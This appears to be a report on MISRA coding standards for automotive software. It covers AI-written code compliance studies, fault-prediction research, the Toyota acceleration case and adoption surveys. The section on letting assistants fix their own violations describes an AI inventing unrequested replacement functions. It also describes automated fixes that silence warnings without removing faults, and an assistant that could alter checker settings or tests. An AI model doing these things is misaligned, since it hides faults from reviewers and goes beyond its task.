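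In the braking function, the controller can break the detector's assumption. Hard braking makes the front of the car dip and tilts the camera downwards. The pedestrian then appears higher in the image, so the detector may overestimate the distance, causing the controller to release the brakes too soon. The detector has still met its requirement, which applies only when the camera tilts by no more than one degree. The controller has also met its requirement if it only has to brake when the reported distance is short. A unit test that replaces the detector with a perfect stand-in would not reveal the problem.

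Damera and colleagues studied a simulated warehouse robot with a similar weakness, since its perception is accurate only while the robot turns slowly. The team left the robot's controller for a language model to write and used a program to calculate what to require of it. The calculation combines the system's requirement with the contracts of the other components:

- The controller may assume that the surroundings behave as the system requirement states, and that each of the other components keeps its promise for as long as that component's own assumption holds.
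- The controller must achieve the system's goal and must also keep the other components' assumptions true.

A theorem about such contracts shows that this is the least restrictive requirement on the controller that still ensures the whole system meets its requirement, provided the other components meet theirs. For the car, the calculation would add a limit on camera tilt, which an engineer thinking only about stopping distances could easily forget.

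The theorem does not guarantee that anyone can build such a controller. A car may be unable to brake at 800 cm/s² without tilting the camera by more than one degree. The engineers would then have to change the detector, perhaps by adjusting its estimate to account for the tilt, and give it a new contract.

The calculation also assumes that the detector meets its one-metre limit. The `satisfy` line only records the claim that it does, and SysML v2 has a separate element, the verification case, for recording the evidence. Damera and colleagues show that if N independent runs, drawn from the conditions in which the system will operate, all succeed, then with confidence 1 − β the probability of a failure in any one run is at most 1 − β^(1/N). Their reference controller succeeded in all 30 simulated runs, which at 95 per cent confidence still allows a failure probability of up to 9.5 per cent.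 Lowering that bound to 0.1 per cent would take 2,995 runs without a failure.

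## Checking code written by AI assistants

A programmer can describe a function in English and have an AI assistant write the C code. Such assistants run on a language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next. Only the generated code goes into the car, not the network, so ordinary coding rules apply to that code.

### Why AI-written code counts as handwritten

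MISRA relaxes some rules for C code that a tool generates from a Simulink model. In *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges*, an article for the toolmaker Parasoft, Rozenau (2025) says that AI-written code must meet the same rules as code written by a person, because a language model lacks the repeatability of a model-based generator. Rozenau also says that static analysis, peer review and unit testing are mandatory for AI-written code.

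MISRA's introduction to automatic code generation does not mention AI, but its comparison of a code generator with a compiler supports the same conclusion. A compiler works from a language with defined rules, while an AI assistant works from a request in English, which has no such rules, and has to guess whatever the request leaves open.

In *MISRA-C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, Flaherty quotes another reason from Jill Britton of Perforce. Britton says the guidance for generated code covers code that no person ever reads or modifies. It can therefore drop rules such as the one against names that differ only by a letter l in place of a digit 1. Programmers do read and edit an assistant's code, so they still need those rules.

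Rozenau, speaking on a Parasoft podcast, expects future guidelines to cover AI explicitly. Until they do, the customer and supplier should state in their re-categorization plan how they will treat AI-written code, and the analyser has to apply the categories for handwritten code to it.

### Measurements under MISRA C++

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, gave five free web assistants the same request, to write popular checksum algorithms in C++ that complied fully with MISRA. A checksum is a number calculated from a message so that the receiver can detect corruption. Umer checked the code against MISRA C++:2008 with the analyser PC-lint Plus.

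| Assistant | Lines of code | Violations | Compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 | No |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

The ranking means little because each assistant answered only once and chose its own algorithms, and the code with the fewest violations did not compile. The totals also include test code. Two lines of it account for 16 of ChatGPT's 18 violations, 12 of them in a single list of test values. Across all five programs, the most common violation was an implicit conversion between signed and unsigned numbers, accounting for 44 of the 155.

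*Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* describes a better-controlled experiment under MISRA C++:2023, with 26 tasks, four models (including GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5) and 20 runs per condition. Without help, the models produced 23 to 29 violations per thousand lines. The researchers then condensed the rules each model broke most often into short instructions and gave the models three, five or ten of them. Violations fell by 44 to 83 per cent, to about four per thousand lines for GPT-5 and o3. The models also broke fewer of the rules the instructions did not mention.

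The 83 per cent in the title is therefore the best result, and it is a poor measure of dangerous faults because most of the original violations concerned one advisory rule, which discourages standard type names such as `int`. A model can satisfy this rule by writing `std::int32_t`, which makes the width explicit but will rarely correct a wrong calculation. The instructions also significantly reduced the number of programs that passed their functional tests in two conditions, GPT-4.1 with three instructions and o3 with ten. At four violations per thousand lines, a program of 50,000 lines would still contain about 200.

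By the same measure, Umer's five programs had about 220 to 1,290 violations per thousand lines. The two studies used different rules and tasks, so the gap does not show how much the models improved.

### Measurements under MISRA C

In *Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models*, Öztop (2026) checked code from six AI assistants against MISRA C:2012 at Middle East Technical University. The assistants included GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Öztop lists the Claude version as "5.5 Sonnet", probably a mistake for Sonnet 4.5, since Öztop generated the code in December 2025.

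Each assistant did two tasks three times, for a total of 36 files. On the first task, a checksum, the assistants averaged only 0.3 to 2.3 violations per file. Results were worse on the second, COBS, an encoding that removes every zero byte from a message so that a zero can mark its end. COBS requires careful handling of pointers and buffer limits.

| Assistant | Violations per COBS file | Runs that worked |
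|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini | 3.0 | 3 of 3, one after a correction |
| ChatGPT | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |

Claude's code had the fewest violations, but in two runs it added zeros to output that should have contained none. Öztop suggests that Claude may prioritise the coding standard over correct logic. Three runs are too few to establish this, but they show that the code with the fewest violations can still produce incorrect output.

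Of the 132 violations in the COBS files, 68 were early returns, which broke the single-exit rule. MISRA has since disapplied that rule, so more than half of the violations would no longer count by default.

Three other violations, all of Rule 18.1, were more serious. This rule forbids pointer arithmetic that leads outside an array. Öztop had asked for an encoder but found these violations in decoders, which only ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot wrote. A reviewer checking traceability under Directive 3.1 would have removed the decoders and the three violations with them.

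In *CertiCoder*, Gou, Yao and colleagues gave programs a joint score for correctness and compliance with MISRA C:2012. They used small open models from the Qwen2.5-Coder family on programming contest problems. At first, almost none of the programs both complied and worked. Training the models on an analyser's results for individual rules raised the joint score and generally preserved correctness.

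None of these measurements covers the strongest models of late 2026. *Can AI Write Compliant Code, and to What Extent?* (2026) tests Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but against SOC 2, a framework for how service companies protect their customers' data. Newer models probably break fewer MISRA rules than those of 2025. A team that wants a figure should run its own checker on AI-generated code of the kind the team writes.

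### A working procedure

The steps are largely those for handwritten code, with more work before the code exists and more suspicion at review.

1. Supply the requirement and the rules. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, describe an assistant that Amazon Web Services built with the car supplier AUMOVIO. Its prompts contain the function's signature, the full text of each requirement, any UML diagram, documentation for the functions it may call, and the coding rules with good and bad examples. For `must_brake`, the prompt would also have to specify what the car does without a valid reading. The MISRA C++:2023 study recommends starting with three or five rules and adding more only while the code still compiles and passes its tests.
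2. Generate the code in small pieces and store the result. Engineers can regenerate C from a Simulink model, but the same prompt may produce a working encoder on Monday and a broken one on Tuesday. The team therefore has to maintain the code itself, and the prompt is only a record of where it came from.
3. Analyse the code with the project's usual MISRA checker before anyone reviews it. In the AUMOVIO system, developers can start a check themselves, because Zinovyeva and colleagues consider a check unreliable if the assistant can skip it. Nine developers tried the system for two weeks. They used the checking function more than any other, including on code they had written themselves.
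4. Review the code against the requirement. The reviewer should look for functions nobody asked for, and for casts or comments whose only purpose is to silence a warning. This takes experience. Öztop warns that junior programmers gain the most speed from assistants but are the least able to spot what is wrong. *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes automatic sanity checks to reduce the reviewer's work.
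5. Test the code with cases that a person has derived from the requirement. An assistant's own tests can be wrong too, and Öztop attributes DeepSeek's one failed COBS run to an error in the test code.
6. Record any deviations. The assistant may draft the record, but a person has to supply the reason and sign it. MISRA accepts four reasons, and none of them is that the assistant wrote it that way.

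### What a clean report leaves open

Suppose the requirement for `must_brake` includes an allowance of 0.3 seconds for the brakes to take hold. An assistant could overlook this and write the first of these two calculations instead of the second:

```c
/* without the delay */
stop_m = (speed_cms * speed_cms) / (200U * decel);

/* with the delay */
stop_m = ((speed_cms * speed_cms) / (200U * decel))
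         + ((speed_cms * 3U) / 1000U);
```

At 50 km/h on a dry road, the first version gives a stopping distance of 12 metres and the second gives 16. If the car starts to brake 12 metres from a pedestrian, it covers about 4 metres in the 0.3 seconds before the brakes take hold, and it hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. A MISRA checker would not flag the mistake, because the 0.3-second delay appears only in the requirement. A test with a pedestrian 15 metres away would expose it.

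A clean static analysis report may not cover every guideline. MISRA C's Directive 4.1 requires a project to minimise run-time failures, and LDRA's *MISRA C:2023 Standards Model Compliance for C / C++* notes that static analysis cannot completely check this. *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) criticises most security evaluations of AI-written code for relying on static analysis alone, which produces warnings without confirming that anything goes wrong when the program runs.

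Low violation counts are particularly misleading if the checker is simple. Zinovyeva and colleagues compared generated C functions with code that AUMOVIO's engineers had written before the assistant existed, and the generated code scored better. They attribute this to what their checkers measure and do not claim that the generated code was better. The checkers only search the text for patterns, so they leave out every rule that depends on how values move through a program. The rules they do check were in the assistant's prompt, whereas the engineers wrote their code without knowing how these checkers would score it.

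### Letting the assistant fix its own violations

Assistants are good at repairing a violation once someone has pointed it out. Umer showed each of the five assistants one violation from its own code, and each corrected it. They did much worse when they had to find the violations themselves. In a further experiment, partly with other versions of the models, Umer gave each assistant its program and the text of a rule it had broken, and asked it to fix every violation. Across three rules, the assistants fixed 42 of 79 violations. ChatGPT fixed all nine of its violations and Copilot three of nine, while DeepSeek missed all five of its sign conversions.

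Dolcetti et al. (2026) similarly found that models detect flaws poorly but can often fix them when told about failed tests or possible vulnerabilities. This supports using a loop in which the checker finds violations and the assistant corrects them. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite LLM4PLC, an earlier system for industrial controllers, in which such a loop and extra training together raised the success rate from 47 to 72 per cent.

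The main objection is that the easiest way to remove a warning may leave the fault in place. An assistant told only to clear the Rule 10.3 warning on `stop_m` can add the same `(uint8_t)` cast as a hurried programmer, but an automatic loop can add hundreds of such casts before anyone reviews them.

A repair can also change more than it should. Umer gave Gemini only the `main` function of its program and asked it to remove an early return. Gemini did so, but it also invented stand-ins for the missing checksum functions, one of which is described as "non-standard" in a code comment. A programmer who pasted in the whole answer would have replaced the real checksum functions with these. The "non-standard" stand-in also contained a condition of the wrong type, a fault that PC-lint Plus had already reported in the original program.

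Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that the model that wrote a piece of code is badly placed to judge whether it needs scrutiny. A second model may not solve this, because in research they cite, the description of a change swayed automated reviewers.

Woven by Toyota's *Agentic AI for a zero accident future* describes the company's MISRA Copilot, which submits each fix as an annotated proposal and never alters code by itself. An experienced engineer accepts or rejects each proposal. This keeps most of the benefit of automated fixes, provided that the engineer compares the old and new code and someone reruns the tests after every accepted fix. The assistant should not be able to change the checker's settings, the tests or the deviation records, because it could then make a warning disappear without correcting the faulty code.

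## Judging whether compliance reduces faults

To judge whether a coding standard reduces faults, researchers have taken finished projects, run a MISRA checker over the old code, and looked at whether the violations were in the places that programmers later had to repair. The cleanest test would be to have many teams build the same product, half of them under the standard's rules, and then count the faults, but that would be very expensive.

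### Matching violations to repaired lines

Boogerd and Moonen (2008), in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards*, studied the driver software for a small card that let phones receive television. The chip maker NXP had written it in about 91,000 lines of C. Its developers followed no coding standard, so nobody had removed the violations before the study, and their database linked each reported problem to the lines they changed to fix it.

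The comparison had four steps:

1. Check 214 successive versions of the code against MISRA-C:2004.
2. Follow each violation from version to version until someone changed or deleted its line.
3. Count a hit if that change was part of a fault repair. Any other change counts as a miss, and so does a violation that survives to the end.
4. Compare each rule's share of hits with 17 per cent, the share of all lines that a repair had touched. Lines picked at random would score about that.

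The checker found violations of 72 rules. Violations of nine of these rules predicted which lines needed repair significantly better than chance, while violations of 29 never fell on such lines. Boogerd and Moonen sorted the rules into three groups, and on average between 3 and 7 per cent of the violations in each group were on lines that needed repair. By this measure, a line that broke a MISRA rule was less likely than an average line to need repair.

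Even nine is a generous count, because four of those rules had only two violations each, one of which was a hit. Two lines picked at random would include at least one repaired line 31 per cent of the time (1 − 0.83²), so one hit in two is weak evidence.

A manager who only plots violations against open faults over time could be misled. In the receiver-card project, violations of 40 rules seemed to track the number of faults from version to version, but only seven of those rules also passed the line-by-line test.

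Boogerd and Moonen (2009), in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults*, repeated the exercise on part of NXP's software for television sets. Ten of 88 rules consistently did better than chance, and about half had no hits. They report that only Rule 8.1, which requires a function's declaration to be visible wherever the program calls it, did well in both projects. Their tables show that Rule 12.13, which discourages mixing `++` with other operators, did too.

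Three of the ten rules concerned arithmetic conversions, which can turn a stopping distance of 312 metres into 56 if done wrongly. An architect on the project had independently suspected that these conversions were causing known faults, and the team was already correcting them. He had found the other rules less useful.

Some of the successful rules may have passed by chance. At a 5 per cent threshold, about four out of 72 or 88 useless rules would do so. The problem is worse in a 2006 study by Basalaj, which compared 18 projects. Boogerd and Moonen point out that it highlighted 12 warning types, out of nearly 900, whose counts rose with the number of faults. At the same threshold, about 45 out of 900 useless warning types would produce such a result.

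The NXP figures probably understate the value of the rules in one respect. If a programmer repairs `nearest_gap` by adding a forgotten check for a null pointer, the repair consists only of new lines, so no existing violation is counted as having located the fault. More importantly, neither NXP team had tried to follow MISRA C, so the results show how well violations locate faults in such code, but not how many faults a team avoids by following the rules from the start. The results also concern only C code, so they can't show whether modelling guidelines such as MAB reduce faults.

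### Corrections that introduce faults

Correcting even a harmless violation can break working code. Both NXP studies cite work at IBM by Adams, who estimated in 1984 that a correction has about a 15 per cent chance of introducing a new fault.

Suppose a programmer rewrites `nearest_gap` to satisfy the old single-exit rule, and replaces the first of its three `return` statements with a flag:

```c
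bool ok = true;

if (!c_assert(gap_m != NULL))
{
    ok = false;          /* was: return false; */
}
/* ... search the list as before ... */
*gap_m = best;
return ok;
```

The original stops at once if the caller passes a null pointer. The new version continues and writes the distance through that pointer, which is undefined behaviour. In the receiver-card project, 2 per cent of the 402 violations of the single-exit rule were on repaired lines, and in the television project none of the 591 were. MISRA's decision to disapply the rule in 2025 fits these figures well.

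Hatton (2005), in *Language subsetting in an industrial context*, turned this risk into a general argument against the early editions. He checked seven commercial packages, about 135,000 lines in total, against MISRA C:1998 and MISRA-C:2004. The packages included an engine management system and the controls of a racing car. He expected about eight real, detectable faults per thousand lines, based on earlier measurements. He calculated that even if the rules caught every one, there would be 50 false alarms for each real fault under the 1998 edition and 35 under the 2004 edition.

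Let *f* be the number of real faults, *g* the number of false alarms and *p* the chance that a correction adds a fault. A team that corrects everything starts with *f* faults and ends with (*f* + *g*)*p*. It has made the code worse if

*f* / *g* < *p* / (1 − *p*).

Under the 2004 edition, the team makes 288 corrections per thousand lines, eight for real faults and 280 for false alarms. If 15 per cent of these corrections introduce a new fault, the team removes eight faults and adds about 43. It would have to keep that rate below about 2.8 per cent to remove more faults than it adds. Hatton concluded that both editions were "far too noisy to be of any real use".

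The arithmetic is right, but 15 per cent is probably too high for most MISRA corrections. Adams measured repairs of real faults, which are harder than putting braces around a statement. The argument also applies only to existing code. A programmer who writes compliant code from the start makes no corrections, so Hatton's formula is mainly a warning against cleaning up old code late in a project.

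A rule that produces many warnings can still be useful. Rule 10.1, on implicit conversions between integer types, was the noisiest in Hatton's ranking for the 2004 edition, but it is also one of the ten rules that predicted faults in the television software.

Later editions of MISRA C flag less harmless code. Hatton complained that the 2004 edition forbade the harmless statement `float32 = 1.5;`, because C treats 1.5 as a double-precision number. According to Bagnara and colleagues, the 2012 guidelines are clearer and target real problems more precisely, so different tools are more likely to give the same results. In the television software, one rule, apparently Rule 2.2, caused 83 per cent of all violations. Rule 2.2 banned comments beginning with `//`, which the 1999 version of C allows. MISRA C has supported that version since 2012.

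Hatton's ratios therefore should not be applied to MISRA C:2025, which also has far more guidelines than either of the two editions he tested. A team that wants to know its own ratio can sample its checker's warnings and count how many reveal a real fault.

### Why a violation count is a poor measure of risk

Suppose the braking software has two modules, an event log and the braking logic. The event log contains 200 violations of the single-exit rule, and the braking logic contains 40 violations of Rule 14.2 in the 2004 edition. Rule 14.2 forbids statements that do nothing, such as `decel == 100U;` typed in place of `decel = 100U;`. The hit rates from the receiver-card project give a rough estimate of how many of these violations are on faulty lines.

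| Module | Violations | Hit rate | Expected on faulty lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| Braking logic | 40 | 26% | about 10 |

The log is five times worse than the braking logic by the count, but the braking logic is more than twice as bad by the estimate. Even the estimate ignores the consequences of a fault, which may kill someone if it is in the braking logic but may spoil a record if it is in the log.

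The estimates also depend heavily on which project's hit rates are used. In the files that changed during the television project, the hit rates for the same two rules were 0 and 2 per cent, which would reduce the estimates to zero and about one. A team therefore can't rely on another project's hit rates to weight its own violations.

### The Toyota case

The best-known argument from violation counts concerns Toyota. After drivers reported unintended acceleration, the American road-safety regulator asked NASA to look for a cause in the electronics. NASA engineers spent about four months in 2010 examining the engine software of the 2005 Camry, and published the results in 2011.

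The software appendix to NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* lists violations of 14 MISRA rules, and the counts add up to 7,134. Michael Barr, whose consultancy publishes BARR-C, later examined the code for people suing Toyota. He reported more than 80,000 violations in *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, his slides for the trial *Bookout v. Toyota*. Safety Research & Strategies (2013) gives his exact figure as 81,514.

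The gap comes mainly from how many rules each side checked. NASA tested only 35, chosen because an existing tool could check them. Most concerned the preprocessor, and three rules about macros account for 7,037 of the 7,134 violations NASA found. Barr checked the full 2004 edition of MISRA C. Toyota's engineers estimated that the company's own coding rules covered half of MISRA C, but Barr found only 11 MISRA rules in them.

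Safety Research & Strategies also describes a rule of thumb from the trial, that every 30 violations bring an average of three minor bugs and one major one. For the same model's software, it predicts 238 major bugs from NASA's violation count and 2,717 from Barr's. The estimate isn't reliable, because it grows elevenfold when someone checks more coding rules.

#### What the counts prove about cause

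NASA reviewed the warnings from its compilers and analysers and found none that led to unintended acceleration. The Transportation Secretary, Ray LaHood, went further and announced that there was no electronic cause. Koopman (2014), who gave expert evidence against Toyota, objects that NASA had little time and limited information, did not analyse the software in a separate monitoring chip, and did not clear the system.

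Barr's argument about the cause depends on the failure of one of the 24 tasks that the Camry's software ran. That task both calculated the throttle position and contained most of the fail-safes. If corrupted memory stopped it, the throttle could stay open while the accelerator pedal had no effect. In one vehicle test with the task stopped, a car with its cruise control set to 68 mph passed 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

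Only a few of the violations matter directly to this argument. One is recursion, which MISRA forbids. Toyota had told NASA that the software used 41 per cent of its 4,096-byte stack, but Barr calculated 94 per cent before allowing for recursion. Toyota's figure left out calls through function pointers, about 350 library and assembly functions, and the operating system's use of the stack. A stack overflow could corrupt the memory that kept the tasks running.

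Another is that the software ignored most error codes from the operating system. The MISRA rule against this predicted faults poorly in NXP's receiver-card project, where only 3 per cent of the rule's violations were on repaired lines. An unchecked error code is harmless unless something goes wrong, so a rule can have a low hit rate and still matter greatly in a rare failure.

Barr could not identify the specific defect with certainty, partly because restarting the car erased the evidence. He told the court that the death of this task was "more likely than not" the cause. The vehicle tests support his account of what happens once the task has died, but neither they nor the 81,514 violations can establish that it died in the crash. The count is better evidence that Toyota did not follow the industry's rules, and a court or an assessor may reasonably ask what else it failed to check.

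### What fault records can miss

Bagnara and colleagues defend the rules on other grounds. MISRA C bans critical undefined and unspecified behaviour, and the resulting subset of C makes it easier to apply formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program has certain properties. A list of repaired faults may not show either benefit.

Undefined behaviour can stay hidden for years. The overflow guard `if (x + 1 > x)` may work until the team upgrades its compiler. The receiver-card study covered about ten months of development, too short to reveal many such faults. In the television project, none of the 38 violations of Rule 9.1, which forbids reading variables before setting them, was on a repaired line. This is weak evidence that such reads are safe, because the checker may have reported only possible violations, or the memory may have happened to contain a usable value.

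A ban on recursion makes stack use easier to analyse, but most recursive functions work correctly, so violations of the ban will rarely coincide with recorded faults. If the software in Toyota's Camry had contained no recursion or function pointers, a tool could have calculated the stack limit without missing the calls they make. Fault counts also leave out portability. *Association between JPL Coding Standard Violations* (2017) reports that portability improved with compliance in the study of 18 projects.

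This defence is good for some rules but weak for others. Bagnara and colleagues class 41 guidelines as protecting a program's defined meaning, less than a quarter of the 175 then current. Rules about layout or a single exit need another justification, usually that they make code easier to read. A benefit that never shows up in fault records is hard to disprove, so a team that relies on it should look for other evidence of it, such as how many loop and stack limits its tools can prove.

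Boogerd and Moonen recommend that a long-running project start with a small set of rules suited to its field and add others as its own history shows that they predict faults. They developed this approach on three industrial cases in *Using Software History to Guide Deployment of Coding Standards* (2009). A project that has to claim MISRA compliance has less freedom, because it can't drop a required guideline just because it predicts faults poorly. It can still use its fault history to decide which violations in old code to correct first and which advisory guidelines to disapply.

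## Who follows these standards and why many projects follow none

In a 2019 survey of people who develop autonomous systems, about a quarter of those who answered the question worked on projects with no coding standard, and about half had no modelling standard (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, 2025). The share without a coding standard was lower in surveys of embedded engineers and of the car industry, at 14 to 18 per cent, but all of these figures depend heavily on who answered.

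### The 2019 survey of autonomous systems

The researchers sent invitations to their own contacts, to mailing lists and to more than 300 people who had written research papers on autonomy. Of the 129 people who responded, 110 had worked on autonomous systems or used model-based software engineering, in which a team develops software from models. Respondents could skip questions, and only 40 answered the ones about standards, which came late in the survey.

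| Coding standard | Share | People (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 10 |
| Other, including internal standards | 24% | 9 |
| NASA | 19% | 7 |
| JPL | 18% | 7 |
| MISRA | 13% | 5 |

| Modelling standard | Share | People (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 18 |
| UML | 26% | 10 |
| Other | 13% | 5 |
| MAAB (now MAB) | 8% | 3 |
| SysML | 5% | 2 |

Some of the published percentages do not correspond to a whole number of people out of 40. They fit a total of 38 almost exactly, so two of the 40 probably gave no usable answer. The 13 per cent who used MISRA are five people whether the total is 38 or 40.

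The percentages are very uncertain because only 38 people answered. Even if the sample had been random, the true share with no coding standard could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 42 per cent. It was not random, because the researchers relied on people they could reach.

Of the 99 people who named their industry, 40 per cent worked in the space industry, 16 per cent in aviation, 13 per cent in the military and only 9 per cent in the car industry. That probably explains why the NASA and JPL standards rank above MISRA. The MISRA figure may also understate how many projects use MISRA's rules, since the upper levels of the JPL standard include many of those rules.

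The figure of 48 per cent without a modelling standard overstates the problem, because the researchers asked everyone, including people whose projects drew no models. Teams had used model-based engineering for only 38 per cent of the autonomous components in the survey. However, just three people named MAAB, the one listed standard that tells engineers how to draw their models.

#### Certification

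Only ten of the 41 people who answered (24 per cent) said their system had gone through certification. Yet 45 per cent of the 97 who graded their application said a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous, the two most severe grades in DO-178C.

The certified projects named NASA's standards, an internal standard, or the Security Technical Implementation Guides (American military instructions for configuring systems securely). None named DO-178C or ISO 26262. Some of the ten systems may therefore have passed only an internal review, and the share that an outside regulator approved could be well below 24 per cent.

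#### Mostly programmed autonomy

Most of the autonomous components in these projects used explicit rules, planning systems or statistical filters, which are all programmed code that coding rules can cover. Only 12 per cent used machine learning, so a poor fit with neural networks is unlikely to be the main reason these projects ignored coding standards.

That share has probably risen since 2019. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey to find out, but do not appear to have published new results by early December 2026.

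### Why other surveys give different figures

The consultancy Barr Group surveyed more than 1,700 embedded engineers. About 28 per cent of them were designing devices that could kill or injure someone, according to *Safety-critical software development surprisingly short on standards, analysis, and review* (Lewis, 2017), an interview with the firm's co-founder Andrew Girson. Among those designing such devices, 17 per cent used no coding standard, 32 per cent used no static analysis and 41 per cent did not review their code comprehensively.

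Two more figures come from Perforce's surveys of the car industry, the *2025 State of Automotive Software Development Report* (2025) and the *2026 State of Automotive Software Development Report* (2026).

| Survey | Who answered | No coding standard |
|---|---|---|
| Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues, 2019 | About 40 people, many of them in space | 26% |
| Barr Group, in Lewis, 2017 | About 480 designers of safety-critical devices | 17% |
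| Perforce, 2025 | 656 people in the car industry | 14% |
| Perforce, 2026 | People in the car industry | 18% |

Chance could explain much of the difference. Both 17 and 18 per cent lie within the plausible range for the 2019 survey, so these figures do not show that developers of autonomous systems neglect coding standards more than other engineers.

The groups also face different obligations. In the 2025 car survey, 83 per cent had to comply with ISO 26262, which calls for modelling or coding guidelines. Most people in the 2019 survey worked in fields that ISO 26262 does not cover.

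Surveys also count the use of standards differently. Perforce counts any team that uses "at least one" standard, even if that is only a general style guide such as Google's for C++. Its respondents could choose several standards, and 53 per cent named MISRA, 39 per cent the C++ Core Guidelines and 36 per cent the AUTOSAR rules. That 53 per cent is not directly comparable with the 13 per cent in the 2019 survey, where each person apparently gave one answer.

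Many teams base their own standard on a published one, so a survey could count them as using either. Bagnara, Barr and Hill (2020), in *BARR-C:2018 and MISRA C:2012*, cite a survey of 1,703 firmware designers in which more than 40 per cent followed project standards based mainly on MISRA C or BARR-C. They add that the sample was not guaranteed to be random.

Perforce and Barr Group both have a commercial interest in coding standards. Perforce sells the analysers QAC and Klocwork, and its 2025 report ends by inviting readers to try them. Barr Group publishes BARR-C. A toolmaker's survey is likely to reach people who already care about code checking, which would make standards look more common than they are. The toolmaker also has a reason to present every team without a standard as a problem.

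Use of coding standards fell from 86 to 82 per cent in 2026, which Perforce calls "alarming", but it was also 82 per cent in 2024, and chance alone can produce a difference of about four points between two random samples of 656. The 2026 report also found the lowest use, 79 per cent, among people whose main concern was safety. They may worry about safety because their team has no standard, so this does not mean that caring about safety makes teams less careful.

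#### Surveys of modelling

Surveys of modelling are harder to compare because people disagree about what counts as modelling. Vogelsang, Amorim and colleagues (2017), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, interviewed 20 experts from 10 German organisations about model-based systems engineering, which uses connected models throughout development instead of relying mainly on text documents. Some of them did not count Simulink, which one called "graphical programming". A team that builds all its controllers in Simulink could therefore truthfully report in one survey that it uses models and in another that it does not.

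An earlier study that Vogelsang and colleagues cite found that only 10 per cent of respondents used model-based systems engineering in their organisation. Among those who used it on real projects, 50 to 80 per cent worked in the defence or aircraft industry.

Pfeiffer and colleagues surveyed the German car industry and received 96 responses, 43 of them complete. Simulink was one of the most popular tools, and informal models, such as PowerPoint diagrams, were also common for communication and documentation. The researchers asked about tools and kinds of model rather than standards, so their results cannot confirm or refute the 48 per cent. PowerPoint does not enforce consistent notation, so an engineer can use an arrow to mean "sends data to" on one slide and "happens before" on the next.

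### Reasons for following none

The 2019 survey did not ask why projects had no standard. Other evidence suggests several reasons but does not show how many projects each one accounts for.

| Possible reason | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Extra work, deadlines and budgets | Practitioners' opinion |
| Old and third-party code | Survey figures on reuse; practitioners' opinion on the effect |
| No duty to certify | Survey figures on certification; the effect is an inference |
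| Research origins | Survey figures for scientists in general, not embedded engineers |
| Little knowledge of the standards | Survey figures |
| A language with no accepted standard | Survey figures on languages; the effect is an inference |
| Weak enforcement | Survey figures from a toolmaker |
| Obstacles to modelling | Opinions that researchers counted in interviews |

#### Extra work

The most specific figures for the development time that compliance adds are in Electronic Design's *The Human Side of MISRA C Compliance*, by Graeme Wintle of the consultancy ByteSnap Design. Wintle estimates that following MISRA C from the start adds 10 to 15 per cent, and that making existing code comply adds 30 to 35 per cent, even if the team's habits already roughly match MISRA's principles.

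On a 40-person-month project, compliance adds four to six person-months if the team starts early and 12 to 14 if it starts late. A manager who first hears of MISRA when a braking controller is nearly finished therefore faces much more extra work.

These figures come from one practitioner's experience, and ByteSnap sells this kind of work. JPL was more optimistic about new code but gave no data either. A team could get a better figure by applying the rules to one module and recording the hours.

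Wintle also describes resentment among experienced programmers, such as one who has a good reason for a `goto` and feels insulted when a tool reports it under Rule 15.1. That rule is only advisory, so the project could have disapplied it. The resentment may be real, but this example supports writing a better re-categorization plan, not going without a standard.

Tools add to the cost. ByteSnap mainly uses the analyser Cppcheck, whose paid version costs about £1,800 to £2,000 per project per year, while analysers certified for car projects can cost tens of thousands. Small companies seem to find enforcement hardest. In the 2025 car survey, 34 per cent of respondents at companies with fewer than 100 employees called enforcing coding standards their biggest challenge in proving compliance, compared with 11 per cent at companies with 10,000 or more.

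Girson suggests that deadlines and limited budgets lead designers of safety-critical devices to skip standards, but the Barr Group figures in the interview do not test this explanation.

#### Old and third-party code

Much autonomous software starts from code that somebody else wrote. In the 2019 survey, 69 people reported where the deployed code for their autonomous functions came from. Of these, 38 per cent said their team had written it from scratch, and 43 per cent said it came from existing libraries or other existing software, sometimes with changes.

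A team might abandon MISRA altogether if its first run of a checker produces thousands of warnings in code that it did not write and may be unable to correct. MISRA lets a project treat adopted code more leniently than its own, so a library with many violations does not justify writing new code without rules.

Reused code also needs its own checks. Only 19 per cent of 33 respondents had specifically verified the software, data or models they reused, and 25 per cent of 32 reported bugs that came from reuse.

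#### No duty to certify

Teams have a strong reason to adopt a standard when a regulator or customer requires evidence. In the 2025 car survey, 45 per cent of respondents who had to comply with ISO 26262 cited a market requirement, 40 per cent a customer requirement and only 14 per cent an internal one.

The lack of a certification requirement cannot fully explain why many projects follow no standard. In the 2019 survey, about 74 per cent of projects used a coding standard, while 24 per cent went through certification. Even if every certified project used a coding standard, about half of all projects must have used one without being certified.

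A lack of suitable standards may have kept some autonomous systems from certification. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues point out that guidance for autonomous and learning systems appeared only after their survey. The lack of such guidance would not have prevented anyone from using MISRA C, which was already 21 years old.

#### Research origins, awareness and language

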